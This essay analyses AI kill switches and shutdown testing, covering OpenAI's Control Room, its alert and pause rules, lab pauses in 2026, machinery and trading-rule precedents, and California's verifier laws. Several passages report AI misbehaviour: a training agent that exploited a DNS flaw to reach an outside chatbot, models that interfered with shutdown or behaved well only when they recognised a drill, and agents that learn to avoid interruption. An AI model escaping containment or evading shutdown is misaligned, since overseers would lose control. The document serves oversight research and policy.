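Control Room's halt takes place on the servers running the model, so it works even if a researcher forgets to give an experiment's program a stop function. Control Room also fails safely. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse every request that depends on it until it is working again, so an agent that disabled it would cut itself off from its own model.

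Halting a model's output does not stop a program from carrying out instructions it already has. For research jobs, OpenAI relies on containment to deal with this. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the company now trains frontier models without an internet connection, inside several layers of isolation, and has its strongest models continually try to break out.

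That article summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. OpenAI's document divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review between them. The first is research in isolation. In the second, employees use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk, because the model's actions now directly affect the company's systems. The third is release to customers.

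The 35-second figure applies to the first stage. 凤凰网 reports that Control Room covers all research jobs using frontier models and that OpenAI is extending it to other research. For public services, OpenAI says it already has ways to take a model down and respond to emergencies, but the report gives no halt time for them. A hospital using an OpenAI model would depend on those arrangements, so their halt time would be more useful to it than the 35-second figure.

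### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) sets out how the company should decide whether to stop a model's activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

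This trigger is well designed because doubt is enough to cause a pause, without proof that the danger is real. How strictly it binds staff is less clear. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes procedures that call for an immediate pause once the time is up, but OpenAI writes that the teams "are expected to" pause.

For now, people decide whether to shut down a model, but OpenAI wants to automate that decision. In a letter of 2 September about the July break-in, it told two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that it was building automated shutdown capabilities. The Next Web reports that the eventual goal is a fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. OpenAI answered only some of the 23 questions Congress had sent and did not hand over the incident logs, which would have helped members judge whether the plan was adequate. Casar called the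 failure to provide the logs deeply concerning.

The two 30-minute periods and the 35 seconds add up to just over an hour. An agent that made one payment a minute could make about 60 more in that time. Eliminating the 35 seconds would make almost no difference, since people spend nearly all of the second half hour deciding what the alert means.

A real case soon followed on 20 September, when an agent doing a training task that involved searching for information found a flaw in the system that turns website names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

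A rule OpenAI had announced a month earlier required the teams to pause the job within half an hour unless they could show that the alert was false, which it wasn't. The system may not have given the alert the highest priority, in which case the rule didn't strictly apply, but a model reaching the internet through a flaw in its training environment looks very much like a breach of a critical security boundary. Judging by the published timings, the decision took too long, although the technology worked well.

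OpenAI has since automated the decision for such cases. If its monitors detect that a model in the research environment has reached the internet, the system alerts the security team and stops the job without waiting for them. With the same detection time, this would have ended the September job in about 15 minutes. The measure is one part of the automatic shutdown that OpenAI described to Congress. It is a sensible place to start because a model in a closed environment has no good reason to be online. Automating a stop will be harder at the second stage, where the model has permission to use the internet.

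OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company will not pass this on to customers. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor all of its training runs that used tools. It now monitors all frontier models in its research environment, but no outside rule requires it to continue.

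### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed their own work several times in 2026, and each company made these decisions itself. OpenAI did not say in its August announcement which person or committee made its decisions.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reported 20 July | Unexpected failures during staff use | Staff access to one model | Limited access, after changes |
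| OpenAI, reported 18 August | The July break-in and early evidence about a new model, Astra | Two weeks of some training; the largest planned run stayed on hold | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold | Astra jobs that did not yet meet stricter security rules | Astra jobs that did, and work on other models |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | The agent that contacted an outside chatbot | Training and testing of the most capable models | Work on less capable models |
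| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident, according to its chief executive | Main training of the next model, for at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research |

The July case is the only one in the table in which a company halted a model that people were already using. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had learned, and then let some staff use the model again. As Perez reads the Preparedness Framework, nothing in it required the pause. The decision was sound, but it depended on the company noticing the failures.

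Astra is the best test of whether a written promise binds a developer, because the Preparedness Framework has a clause for this situation. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities. It required the strictest security for all Astra work, and many jobs stayed paused until staff moved them to safer environments. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold.

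Development slowed but did not halt. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the decision. OpenAI could reasonably say it kept its promise, because the work that continued met the new security rules. An outsider would struggle to prove otherwise, since OpenAI both wrote the rules and judged whether each job met them. If the models behind the break-in had already crossed one of the company's red lines, as some experts suggested to Fortune in July they might have, the restrictions came weeks late.

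When OpenAI took processors away from Astra, it assigned 17.2% more to its other classes of model. This made up for about 85% of the reduction, so the total hardly changed. If the danger lies in one model, a company can rightly stop that model and continue its other work. But OpenAI was not doing much less research overall, though readers who saw the headlines about a pause might well have thought it was.

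The two-week pause covered only reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, and only for the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. The September pause was broader, stopping both training and testing of the most capable models for eleven days while the company investigated the cause and added blocks in two separate layers.

Anthropic took longer to slow down. In August it said it did not need to, The Next Web reports. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and that the companies coordinate checks on their models' capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model until January to improve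 security and alignment. Anthropic will also hold back the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

Of these pauses, only the restrictions on Astra clearly followed from a threshold in a published framework. Incidents prompted most of the others, and Anthropic's followed from its own judgement. In that sense, the companies did more than they had promised. But customers and regulators could not have predicted these decisions from the frameworks, or demanded them if the companies had chosen to continue.

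### When a promise becomes enforceable

Most of the promises above fail at least two of the four conditions for an enforceable rule. They name the company, but nobody can say exactly when a risk is "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI's 35-second limit is much clearer, because timing a halt would settle whether the company had met it. However, no outsider has a right to time one, and OpenAI would face no penalty for missing the limit.

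A law can make developers' promises enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and a developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. The developer still chooses most of what the framework promises.

The document a promise appears in therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI's framework for SB 53 is the Frontier Governance Framework, which promises to "mitigate and contain" incidents. The promise to "halt further development" is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A state lawyer might argue that the two should be read together because the Frontier Governance Framework says both describe OpenAI's practices, but the argument would be weak because the same passage presents the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's own approach to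 the most serious risks. The 35-second and 30-minute figures come from posts on the company's website.

This gives developers an incentive to keep their precise promises out of the document that the law enforces. A company that promised a 35-second halt in its legal framework would risk a penalty every time a halt took 40 seconds, but it would risk very little if it promised only to contain incidents. Legislators could remove the incentive by requiring every framework to state a halt time, who can order a halt and what happens to an alert that nobody has resolved. Developers could still choose different times for different systems.

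In Europe, the Code of Practice works less directly. Perez notes that the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine under the AI Act. A customer can also make a promise binding by writing it into a contract, as the hospital did with its five-minute limit. A large hospital group can probably do this, but a furniture maker is much less likely to succeed because it will usually have to accept the seller's terms.

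OpenAI now favours some binding rules. Its October 2026 policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls on governments to enact safety and security requirements. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, an organised argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI accepts that AI developers cannot yet match those industries' rigour.

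Under OpenAI's proposal, training would stop unless the company had evidence of safety, whereas a threshold lets training continue until someone finds evidence of danger. The November document moves in this direction, since 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or delay a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. In September the company was still working on a framework to codify these practices. If OpenAI added the requirement to its Frontier Governance Framework, California could seek a penalty when a training run went ahead without the documents.

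## How can a rule about human control be turned into a test?

A rule about human control becomes a test when two people who watch the same shutdown would have to agree on whether it passed. The AI Act's phrase "come to a halt in a safe state" doesn't meet this standard, because the Act sets no time limit for halting and doesn't define a safe state. One remedy is to list what the phrase leaves open and attach a measurement to each item. Engineers have done this for machinery and chemical plants, and regulators have done much of it for computerised trading.

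### Seven criteria from one clause

The hospital's contract for its scheduling agent goes further than the Act by requiring the software firm to reach the safe state within five minutes. But it doesn't define that state or specify when the five minutes end.

"Come to a halt" doesn't specify who can trigger the stop, which parts of the system it covers or how long it may take. "In a safe state" doesn't specify what condition the timetable must be in afterwards. The clause also needs three things it doesn't mention. The stop has to be independent of the agent, or it may fail when the agent misbehaves. Someone has to keep records that show what happened. Restarting has to be subject to conditions, because a halt achieves little if a cloud server starts the program again a minute later.

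The thresholds below are illustrative. They come from no law or standard, and a different hospital might reasonably choose others.

| Criterion | What a tester measures | Example threshold (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger the stop | Whether the manager on duty can give an order that the firm accepts, without a second signature | Every manager on the rota, at any hour |
| Scope | Which of the agent's keys, programs and message queues still work after the stop | None of this hospital's; all of every other hospital's |
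| Halt time | Time from the order to the agent's last change to the timetable or last text to a patient | Five minutes |
| Safe state | Appointments missing from both the old slot and the new one; time until staff can book by hand | No missing appointments; 15 minutes |
| Independence | Whether the stop works while the agent's program ignores every command | Works in every drill |
| Records | Share of the agent's last hour of actions that staff can reconstruct from logs it cannot alter | All of them, kept for a year |
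| Restart | Who restarted the agent, and on what written evidence | A named person, after recording the cause; never automatic |

Suppose the hospital adds some invented patients to the timetable and holds a drill in which the duty manager gives the order at 2:00 a.m. The agent's program stops at 2:03, but the phone company keeps sending the agent's queued texts until 2:07. The software firm passes if timing ends when the program stops, but it fails under the definition in the table. Failing it seems right, because in a real incident a patient could still get a false cancellation at 2:07. The furniture maker's four waiting payment orders would raise the same problem.

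The criteria also conflict. Stopping the agent instantly gives an excellent halt time, but the agent may have deleted an appointment from Monday and not yet entered it for Thursday. Letting it finish that move takes a few seconds longer. The firm should have to meet both the halt time and the safe state in the same drill, because a contract that sets only a halt time rewards an abrupt stop, and one that describes only a safe state rewards a slow one.

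### What machinery standards require of an emergency stop

The standards for industrial machines separate several kinds of stopping that the AI Act leaves together. IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines from the IEC (2016), an international standards body, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0:** the stop immediately removes power from the parts that move the machine.
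- **Category 1:** the machine uses its power to come to a controlled stop, and then loses it.
- **Category 2:** the machine comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power.

An emergency stop must normally be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine. Removing power at once isn't always safer. A heavy saw blade may spin for a while after its motor loses power, but braking it with the motor could stop it sooner.

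For the invoice agent, cancelling the bank key at once is roughly a category 0 stop, and it leaves invoice 96 marked as unpaid. Letting the program record invoice 96 before cancelling the key is closer to category 1. Telling the agent to pause while it still holds a working key is category 2. If the machinery rule were applied to AI agents, a pause would therefore not count as an emergency stop. A tester can easily check for this by trying each of the agent's keys afterwards to see whether any still works.

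IEC 60204-1 allows an exception where removing power would create a new danger. The machine may stay powered after it stops, as long as something monitors it and removes the power if it fails to stay stopped. A hospital might need a similar exception if its wards read the timetable through the agent. The agent could keep permission to display appointments but lose permission to change them, and it would lose all access if it tried to change one.

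Another standard, ISO 13850, covers the design of emergency stops in general. Its Chinese edition, SAC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), requires that a single human action be enough to start the stop. The stop must always be available and must override the machine's other functions without impairing protections such as fire suppression. Designers must also consider the consequences of a stop in advance, when they choose the stop category and any shutdown sequence, so that the person deciding whether to press the button does not have to.

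This would help the duty manager a great deal, because she can't work out at two in the morning what a halt will do to forty patients. It fits poorly with the advice of Feldgoise and colleagues, who want officials to look for the least disruptive intervention before ordering a shutdown, but the two approaches suit different systems. The hospital and the software firm can make a halt of one scheduling agent nearly harmless in advance. Nobody can do that for a model that hundreds of millions of people use, often through companies its developer has never dealt with, so whoever stops that model has to weigh the effects at the time.

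ISO 13850 also defines the "span of control" of an emergency stop as the section of machinery it stops. By default, this is the whole machine. Designers may divide the span if, for example, stopping all the linked machinery would create additional hazards, but operators must then be able to see at each button what it stops. An AI company's control panel could meet this requirement with a plain label such as "stops this customer's agents" or "stops the model for everyone".

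Releasing the button must permit a restart but not trigger one, and the instructions must tell staff to inspect the machine for the cause of the stop before releasing the button. A cloud service that automatically restarts a halted agent would fail on this point. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models ended with something like an inspection, though no AI law had made that a condition of restoring access. Perez reports that Anthropic restored access after training a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method of getting around its safeguards.

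### Trading firms and their kill switches

Machinery standards require a machine to stop as quickly as practicable and let the designer decide how many seconds that is. Trading rules are in some ways a closer precedent for AI agents, because a trading algorithm is also software that sends instructions to other companies' computers.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use in an emergency. Completed trades stand, like the furniture maker's 90 completed payments. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that information, it might have to cancel every order to stop one faulty algorithm.

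Other parts of the regulation cover most of the seven criteria:

- Compliance staff must have direct access to the kill functionality, or be in contact at all times with someone who does.
- Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event.
- The firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, which is the market's version of a safe state.
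- After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- The firm must reconcile its own logs with records from trading venues, brokers and others.

The firm must also test its emergency contact procedures, including those for use outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach one another in time. Such a test would have helped the hospital technician who needed a signature from the head of IT, who was asleep.

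In its annual self-assessment, the firm must check that its controls, including the kill functionality, can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Its risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors, if it has any, review the report, and senior management approves it. The self-assessment form from the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, lists the regulation's articles one by one, with an entry for the kill functionality.

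Testing at double the peak load is a good idea for AI companies to copy, because a switch that can halt ten agents may not halt ten thousand. But the company still assesses its own performance. The regulation also doesn't define "immediately", so a firm whose cancellations took two minutes could argue that it had complied.

The American equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. A broker with direct access to a market must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. With some exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over them. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The rule does not expressly require a kill switch.

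The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its order router ran out of control for about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, which still held code that Knight no longer used. That morning's orders activated the old code, which did not register when an order had been filled and so kept trading. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router made more than four million trades.

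Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The firm also lacked adequate written procedures for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they made the problem much worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old code there too.

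Knight paid a $12 million penalty, and the SEC faulted both its controls and its chief executive's annual certification. The case is a strong argument against relying on self-assessment alone. It also suggests that a drill should begin with an ambiguous warning rather than a clear order to shut down, because nobody at Knight ordered the router stopped in time.

### Decision time and halt time

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each takes one action every 10 seconds, for a total of 100 actions a second. OpenAI's research switch can take up to 35 seconds to halt a job, during which these agents would take 3,500 actions. They would take 180,000 in the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its teams to rule out a false alarm.

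| Stage | Length | Actions by 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Alert under the EU trading rule | 5 seconds | 500 |
| Halt | 35 seconds | 3,500 |
| Decision | 30 minutes | 180,000 |

Making the halt instantaneous would prevent 3,500 actions, while deciding one minute earlier would prevent 6,000. A test that timed only the halt would cover about 2% of the period between the alert and the last action. Most of those actions might be harmless, such as opening a file, so the figures measure exposure, not damage. Even so, a company that advertises its halt time but doesn't measure its decision time omits the longer part of the delay.

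The calculation behind the table is:

actions before the stop = actions per second × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

A company can also start from the harm it can tolerate and work out how often its agents may act or how quickly it must be able to halt them. Perez similarly notes that no rule can shorten the distance a train needs to brake, but a speed limit can keep that distance acceptable. Suppose the company runs 1,000 agents and could check and undo 10,000 actions after an incident. If people need half an hour to decide, each agent may act only about once every three minutes. If each agent has to act every 10 seconds, the company has 100 seconds to detect the problem, decide and halt the agents. No committee can meet in that time, so software would have to pause the agents first and people would have to review the pause afterwards.

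That would cause more false alarms, and whether this is acceptable depends on how disruptive a pause is. A few unnecessary pauses a week would hardly matter for an agent that sorts old invoices. If the agent schedules emergency surgery, each pause would have its own risks, and the hospital might do better to slow the agent down instead of pausing it.

### How often to test a switch

A shutdown switch that once worked can break without anyone noticing until they need it. Chemical plants have the same problem with their emergency shutdown systems, so they run proof tests. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines a proof test as a "periodic test performed to detect dangerous hidden failures", as quoted in Emerson's *About Proof-testing*. If staff find a failure, they repair the system to as near new as they can.

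HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives a simplified formula for the chance that such a system will fail when someone needs it:

average probability of failure = rate of dangerous failures × time between tests ÷ 2

The calculation divides by two because a failure stays hidden, on average, for half the interval between tests. It can happen at any point in that interval, from just after one test to just before the next.

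Suppose a shutdown switch suffers a dangerous hidden failure once every ten years on average, a rate of 0.1 a year. With yearly tests, the average probability that it will fail when needed is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5%. With monthly tests, the average probability for the same switch is 0.1 × 1/12 ÷ 2, or about 0.42%, which is one-twelfth as high.

The formula is an approximation that works when failures are rare and repairs are quick. It also applies only to systems that people need once a year or less, so it doesn't cover a company that halts agents every week. For that company, each real halt serves as a test if someone records whether it worked.

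IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard, requires plants to set how often they test by calculating the average probability of failure, according to *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, a guide by the safety consultancy Risknowlogy. But full tests are expensive and often interrupt production, so operators have a reason to postpone them. An AI company would have even more reason, because a full test of its largest switch would cut off every customer.

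As a compromise, the company could run partial tests, such as halting one customer's agents this month, with that customer's consent, and one data centre next month. If monthly partial tests could reveal 80% of the possible failures, and only a yearly full test could reveal the rest, the average probability of failure would be about 1.3%, compared with 5% for yearly tests alone. About three quarters of that 1.3% would come from failures that the partial tests can't reveal, so the company would still need the yearly test.

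### How many successful drills are enough

The proof-test formula requires a failure rate. Plant operators can get it from records of how often valves and sensors fail, but nobody has comparable records for AI shutdown switches. A company could try to estimate the rate from its own drills, though this takes more drills than most people expect.

Suppose a company holds 12 shutdown drills and all of them succeed. If the switch failed in 22% of attempts, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be 0.78^12, or about 5%. The 12 successes therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 22% at the usual 95% confidence level, but they don't rule out a rate of 15%, which would be terrible for an emergency control.

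To show that the failure rate is below 1%, the company needs enough drills that a switch with a 1% failure rate would have no more than a 5% chance of passing them all. That takes 299 drills, or about 25 years at one a month. For larger numbers of drills, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of successful drills, so 300 successes give a limit of about 1%.

The company can partly solve this problem by testing the machinery and the people separately. Software can start and halt a harmless test agent hundreds of times overnight, which would give good evidence about the technical part of the switch. Drills that require waking a manager to make the decision will always be few, but they give staff practice, and 12 of them would almost certainly reveal a failure that occurs half the time. The company should publish the two sets of results separately, because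 "300 successful tests" would be misleading if a person made the decision in only four of them.

### What standards written for AI add

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), usually known as TS 8200, is a technical specification on keeping AI systems controllable. It covers how to observe and change a system's state, how to transfer control, what resources the transfer uses, and how to verify and validate controllability.

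The transfer of control is the most useful addition to the older precedents. A conveyor belt stands still when someone stops it, but when someone stops the scheduling agent, the hospital's patients still need operations and a person has to take over the bookings. ISO/IEC's draft of 2023 notes that both sides can be uncertain during such a handover. The booking clerk may not know which changes the agent has already made, and the agent may still treat a slot as free after the clerk has filled it. The table of criteria therefore includes the time until staff can book by hand, so that a drill covers the handover instead of ending when the agent stops.

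The draft also states that people can test how effective control is, and it has separate clauses on functional and non-functional testing. In software engineering, a functional test would check whether the hospital's stop works at all, while a non-functional test would typically measure qualities such as its speed. Annexes give examples of how to document the results.

TS 8200 deliberately leaves open who or what should be in charge. The controller may be a person or "another external agent", which could be a second piece of software. The draft's introduction says that control should ideally pass within reasonable time limits but gives no number. An organisation could use the document to structure a test, though it would have to set its own thresholds and decide who gives the order.

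European standards could have more legal force. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards to support the AI Act, and one draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Providers can comply in other ways, but most will probably prefer the legal certainty. The final standard's wording on stopping a system will therefore largely determine whether a provider can fail Article 14.

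A standard that covers everything from recruitment software to traffic control can't sensibly set one halt time for every system. It could instead require each provider to declare a halt time and a safe state for its own system and demonstrate both in a drill. If the standard required only a description of the stopping procedure, a provider whose system was slow to stop would pass as long as the description was well written.

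### Where the precedents fit AI badly

The proof-test formula assumes that failures occur at a steady rate, as they roughly do when many valves corrode. AI software changes far more often than a valve, and each change may break the switch. Suppose a company updates its agents every week, and each update has a 1% chance of disabling the switch without anyone noticing. After a year without tests, there is about a 41% chance that the switch is broken. A yearly proof test would be nearly useless here, and the hospital's two drills a year are too few.

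The company should test the switch after every update, before the new version reaches customers. EU trading rules already require firms to test an algorithm before its first use and before any substantial update. Automated tests make this affordable, but the company also has to treat its suppliers' changes as updates. If the AI company replaces the model behind the scheduling agent, the software firm may need to repeat its tests even though its own code hasn't changed.

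The drill calculation has a different weakness, because it assumes that the drills are independent. Three hundred drills on the same server, with the same staff and the same fault, provide much less evidence than 300 independent drills. At Knight Capital, seven of the eight servers had the right code, so tests on those seven would have succeeded and revealed nothing about the eighth. Testers should vary the server, the hour, the shift and the type of fault, and even then treat the calculated 1% as optimistic.

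Drills may also affect the system under test. Perez cites the researchers Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who showed that a system trained by trial and error can learn from repeated interruptions either to avoid them or to seek them out. An agent might also behave well only when it recognises a drill. Volkswagen's cars did something similar in emissions tests, but because the company's managers and engineers had programmed them to. This possibility is another reason for the independence criterion, since a bank can cancel an agent's key whether or not the agent has noticed the drill.

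The comparison with a chemical plant is perhaps weakest when several companies are involved. A plant's operator usually controls the whole plant, but the harm from an AI agent, and the means of stopping it, may be spread across several firms. Suppose the invoice agent can be halted safely only if the bank, the software firm, the cloud company and the AI company all act. Each acts on time in 95% of its own drills. If their failures are unrelated, all four will act on time in only about 81% of cases. The furniture maker would then face a failure in almost one emergency out of five, even though every firm could truthfully report a good result.

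Trading law deals with part of this problem. An investment firm remains fully responsible for software it buys from others. If it lets clients trade through its market access, it must be able to stop their orders and can't pass the blame to them. No company has equivalent responsibility for and control over the invoice agent, so the four companies would need to run a joint drill. The finance director would give a single order, and a tester would time how long it took until no payment, email or change to the accounts was still in progress at any of them.

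## Who checks that a shutdown mechanism works?

The hospital's contract lets it hold two shutdown drills a year to check whether the scheduling agent stops. A customer without such a clause has to rely on checks by others, who could be the developer, an independent verifier, a regulator, or auditors who arrive after an official has ordered a shutdown. The AI laws in force in Europe and California don't expressly require any of them to hold a drill.

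| Who checks | When | With what access | Is a drill compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, under the EU AI Act | Before sale, and again after a substantial change | Everything it has | Not by name; the provider must test, but chooses the tests |
| An independent verifier, under California's new laws | When a company hires one | Whatever the company agrees to | No |
| A regulator, such as the EU's AI Office | When its information is insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk | Up to everything the developer's own staff can use, or more | No, but it could hold one |
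| Auditors, under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act | After a company confirms that it has obeyed an order | Records, telemetry and the site | No; they examine a halt that has already happened |

### The developer's own assessment

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment to establish that it meets the AI Act's requirements, including the stop button in Article 14. For recruitment software and most other uses on the Act's list of sensitive uses, Article 43 lets the provider carry out this assessment alone. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration that the system complies, and adds the CE mark. The mark on these systems therefore shows only that the provider believes the stop button works.

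Some systems need an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body. Medical devices often do, because medical device rules already require one. So do systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, unless the provider has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. A notified body can ask for further tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself. It could therefore insist on seeing the system halt, though the Act leaves that to its judgement.

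Article 9 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to test that it meets the Act's requirements, using metrics and thresholds the provider has set beforehand. The technical documentation must include signed and dated test reports. A strict authority could read these rules as requiring at least one test of the stop button. But since the provider chooses the metrics, it could record when the scheduling agent's program stopped and leave out the queued texts that reached patients four minutes later.

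The assessment is also too infrequent for software. A provider must repeat it after a "substantial modification", which roughly means an unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Most weekly updates won't meet that definition, although any of them could break the shutdown mechanism. Providers don't have to carry out these assessments until December 2027.

There is a reasonable case for self-assessment, because the provider knows where its agents run and which keys they hold, while an outsider might need weeks to find out. Sending every recruitment system to a notified body would also take many assessors. But the provider has an interest in passing, and Knight Capital's chief executive had certified the firm's controls before they failed.

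General-purpose models don't go through a conformity assessment. Their developers write technical documentation, and the developers of the riskiest models must also assess and reduce the risks. A hospital may therefore buy an agent built on such a model without anyone outside the AI company ever having seen the model's servers stop accepting requests on command.

### California's verifiers and auditors

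California is trying to create a profession of outside checkers. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which covers verifiers, and AB 1405, which covers auditors.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which carries the final text, applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether each applicant has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it would assess. It must also write procedures for deciding whether to suspend or drop a verifier, for example over misleading audit reports or cybersecurity lapses.

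The law doesn't mention shutdown, and it doesn't require companies to hire one of these verifiers. A press release on the California State Senate website calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". The law does give companies one reason to take part, which is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, although it doesn't settle the case.

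An earlier version of the bill would have had a state commission write standards for assessing AI systems, with a minimum level and a more demanding one, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law has no commission. The agency must consider existing standards when it sets its criteria for verifiers, but the verifiers propose their own methods. Two verifiers could therefore time the same switch differently and report different results while both following the law.

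AB 1405 covers a wider group, anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The final text, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors and eventually bans unregistered auditors from this work. The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register.

It is unclear whether AB 1405 would cover a test of a kill switch, because no California law requires developers to have one. The best argument that it would relies on SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a framework promised a working kill switch, the developer would need one to comply with state law, so AB 1405 would cover an audit of it.

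Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought two of the deadlines forward:

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and application rules for verifiers | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Public register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

The register may therefore be open for 13 months while unregistered auditors can still lawfully do the same work. The legislature will also have to wait to learn how the scheme is going, because a verifier files its first annual report no sooner than 12 months after designation.

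### Testing a switch continuously

The same order raised the idea of a kill switch subject to continuous independent checks. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names four outside advisers on this and related proposals: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Goldman wrote that one of the hardest questions was "whether a model can be reliably shut down".

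Neither the order nor the announcement explains how ongoing checks would work. The verifier, instead of the developer, could run automated halts of a test agent on the developer's servers at random times and receive the results directly. If a software update disabled the switch on Tuesday, the verifier would probably know by Wednesday. Halting one test agent reveals little about whether the developer could withdraw the model from everyone, so the verifier would still need occasional larger drills to test that.

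Some models have interfered with shutdown in experiments, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models now often suspect they are being tested. A model's good behaviour in a test therefore cannot replace a test of the external mechanism that stops it.

### Independence, access and competence

One objection to private verifiers is that the companies they check will choose and pay them. SB 813 allows payment at market rates and forbids any payment that depends on the result. A verifier therefore can't receive a bonus for passing a company, but one that fails a large client may still lose next year's contract. Defenders can reply that companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, whose work investors still find useful. They can also point to AB 1405, which has stricter rules. It bars auditors from assessing their own work, and bars their staff from auditing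 anything they were materially responsible for at the same company in the previous 12 months.

Those rules became weaker before they were enacted. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars it only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company afterward has a reason to be lenient. If California makes verification compulsory, it would be better for the state to assign the verifiers, or at least to fix their contracts for several years so that a company can't end them over a bad result.

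Access is a more serious problem, because neither law gives a verifier the right to see anything. AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to describe any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available, but the report goes to the company that commissioned it, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. A customer could hear that a developer had passed an audit without learning that the auditor couldn't test the shutdown mechanism.

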